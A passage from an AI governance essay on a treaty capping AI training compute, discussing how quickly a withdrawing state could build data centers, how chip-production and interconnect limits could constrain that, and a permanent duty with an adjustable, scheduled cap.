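The party that begins preparing at the end of year eight has enough time. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's earlier *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as typical, and four or five as possible for some of the biggest sites.

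It also costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware (Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub*). Warheads stored in case New START ended earned no income, but a data center can earn back its cost by running existing AI systems, which a cap on training leaves legal. The party could truthfully tell inspectors that it was building for its customers. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

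Once the cap ended, the party could act very quickly. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The largest training runs so far have probably exceeded that number, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but not by so much that the same chips would need years to match them.

In 1967 the United States argued that an early exit date encourages states to prepare for it. That argument is weaker for AI, because companies will build most of the necessary equipment under a permanent cap as well as a temporary one. An end date does let a government know when to have its chips, staff and training plans ready. But without one, both powers would still be within weeks of a very large training run.

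The agreement therefore has to limit preparation for withdrawal. Scher and colleagues would let the governing council restrict how many AI chips are made worldwide each year, so that no party could build up a large surplus before leaving. They also point out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could require slow cables, and a party would then have to rewire its data centers to train, which would be hard to hide. This protection may not last, because AI companies keep publishing ways to train over slower connections, as Barnett notes.

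Each of these measures has drawbacks. Limits on chip production would also restrict medical research and ordinary business uses, and governments that accepted a cap because it did not affect existing AI might refuse them.

### A permanent duty with a movable number

If a fixed compute cap cannot stay useful for ten years, voting in year ten to make it permanent makes little sense. The parties could instead make the duty to enforce a cap permanent and put the number in an annex. The main text would say that each party "shall prevent any training run above the limit in force". The annex would set the limit and the procedure for adjusting it, within a range that the Senate and other legislatures had approved at the start.

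The annex needs a default of its own, so that a single veto cannot block every cut. The default could lower the cap to a third of its previous level each year unless the parties, including both leading powers, decide otherwise. This schedule would be somewhat wrong, but probably less wrong than a fixed cap. If the computing power needed actually fell to a sixth of its previous level each year, the scheduled cap would be 32 times too loose after five years, while a fixed cap would be about 7,800 times too loose. If the computing power needed fell only by half each year, the scheduled cap would be nearly eight times too strict after five years, and the parties could pause the schedule.

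Raising the cap calls for more caution than lowering it. Finke observes that raising a compute limit far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement. If a technical committee can raise the cap by simple majority, it can end the agreement the same way, regardless of the duration clause. A large increase should therefore require the same majority, including both leading powers, as ending the agreement.

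A falling cap also has a practical lower limit. If it starts at 10²⁴ operations and falls to a third of its previous level each year, it takes a little over four years to reach 10²², the level below which Scher and colleagues would require no oversight. If it fell much further, inspectors would have to police ordinary computers. Barnett expects governance based on computing power to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a dangerous system.

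The permanent duty need not mention computing power. Scher and colleagues begin their draft with a promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means", and treat unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to do so. Exceeding a limit then serves as evidence of a violation, and the parties can replace the limit with another measure when it stops working. If no replacement existed, the promise would still bind them, but they could not reliably check that the others were keeping it.
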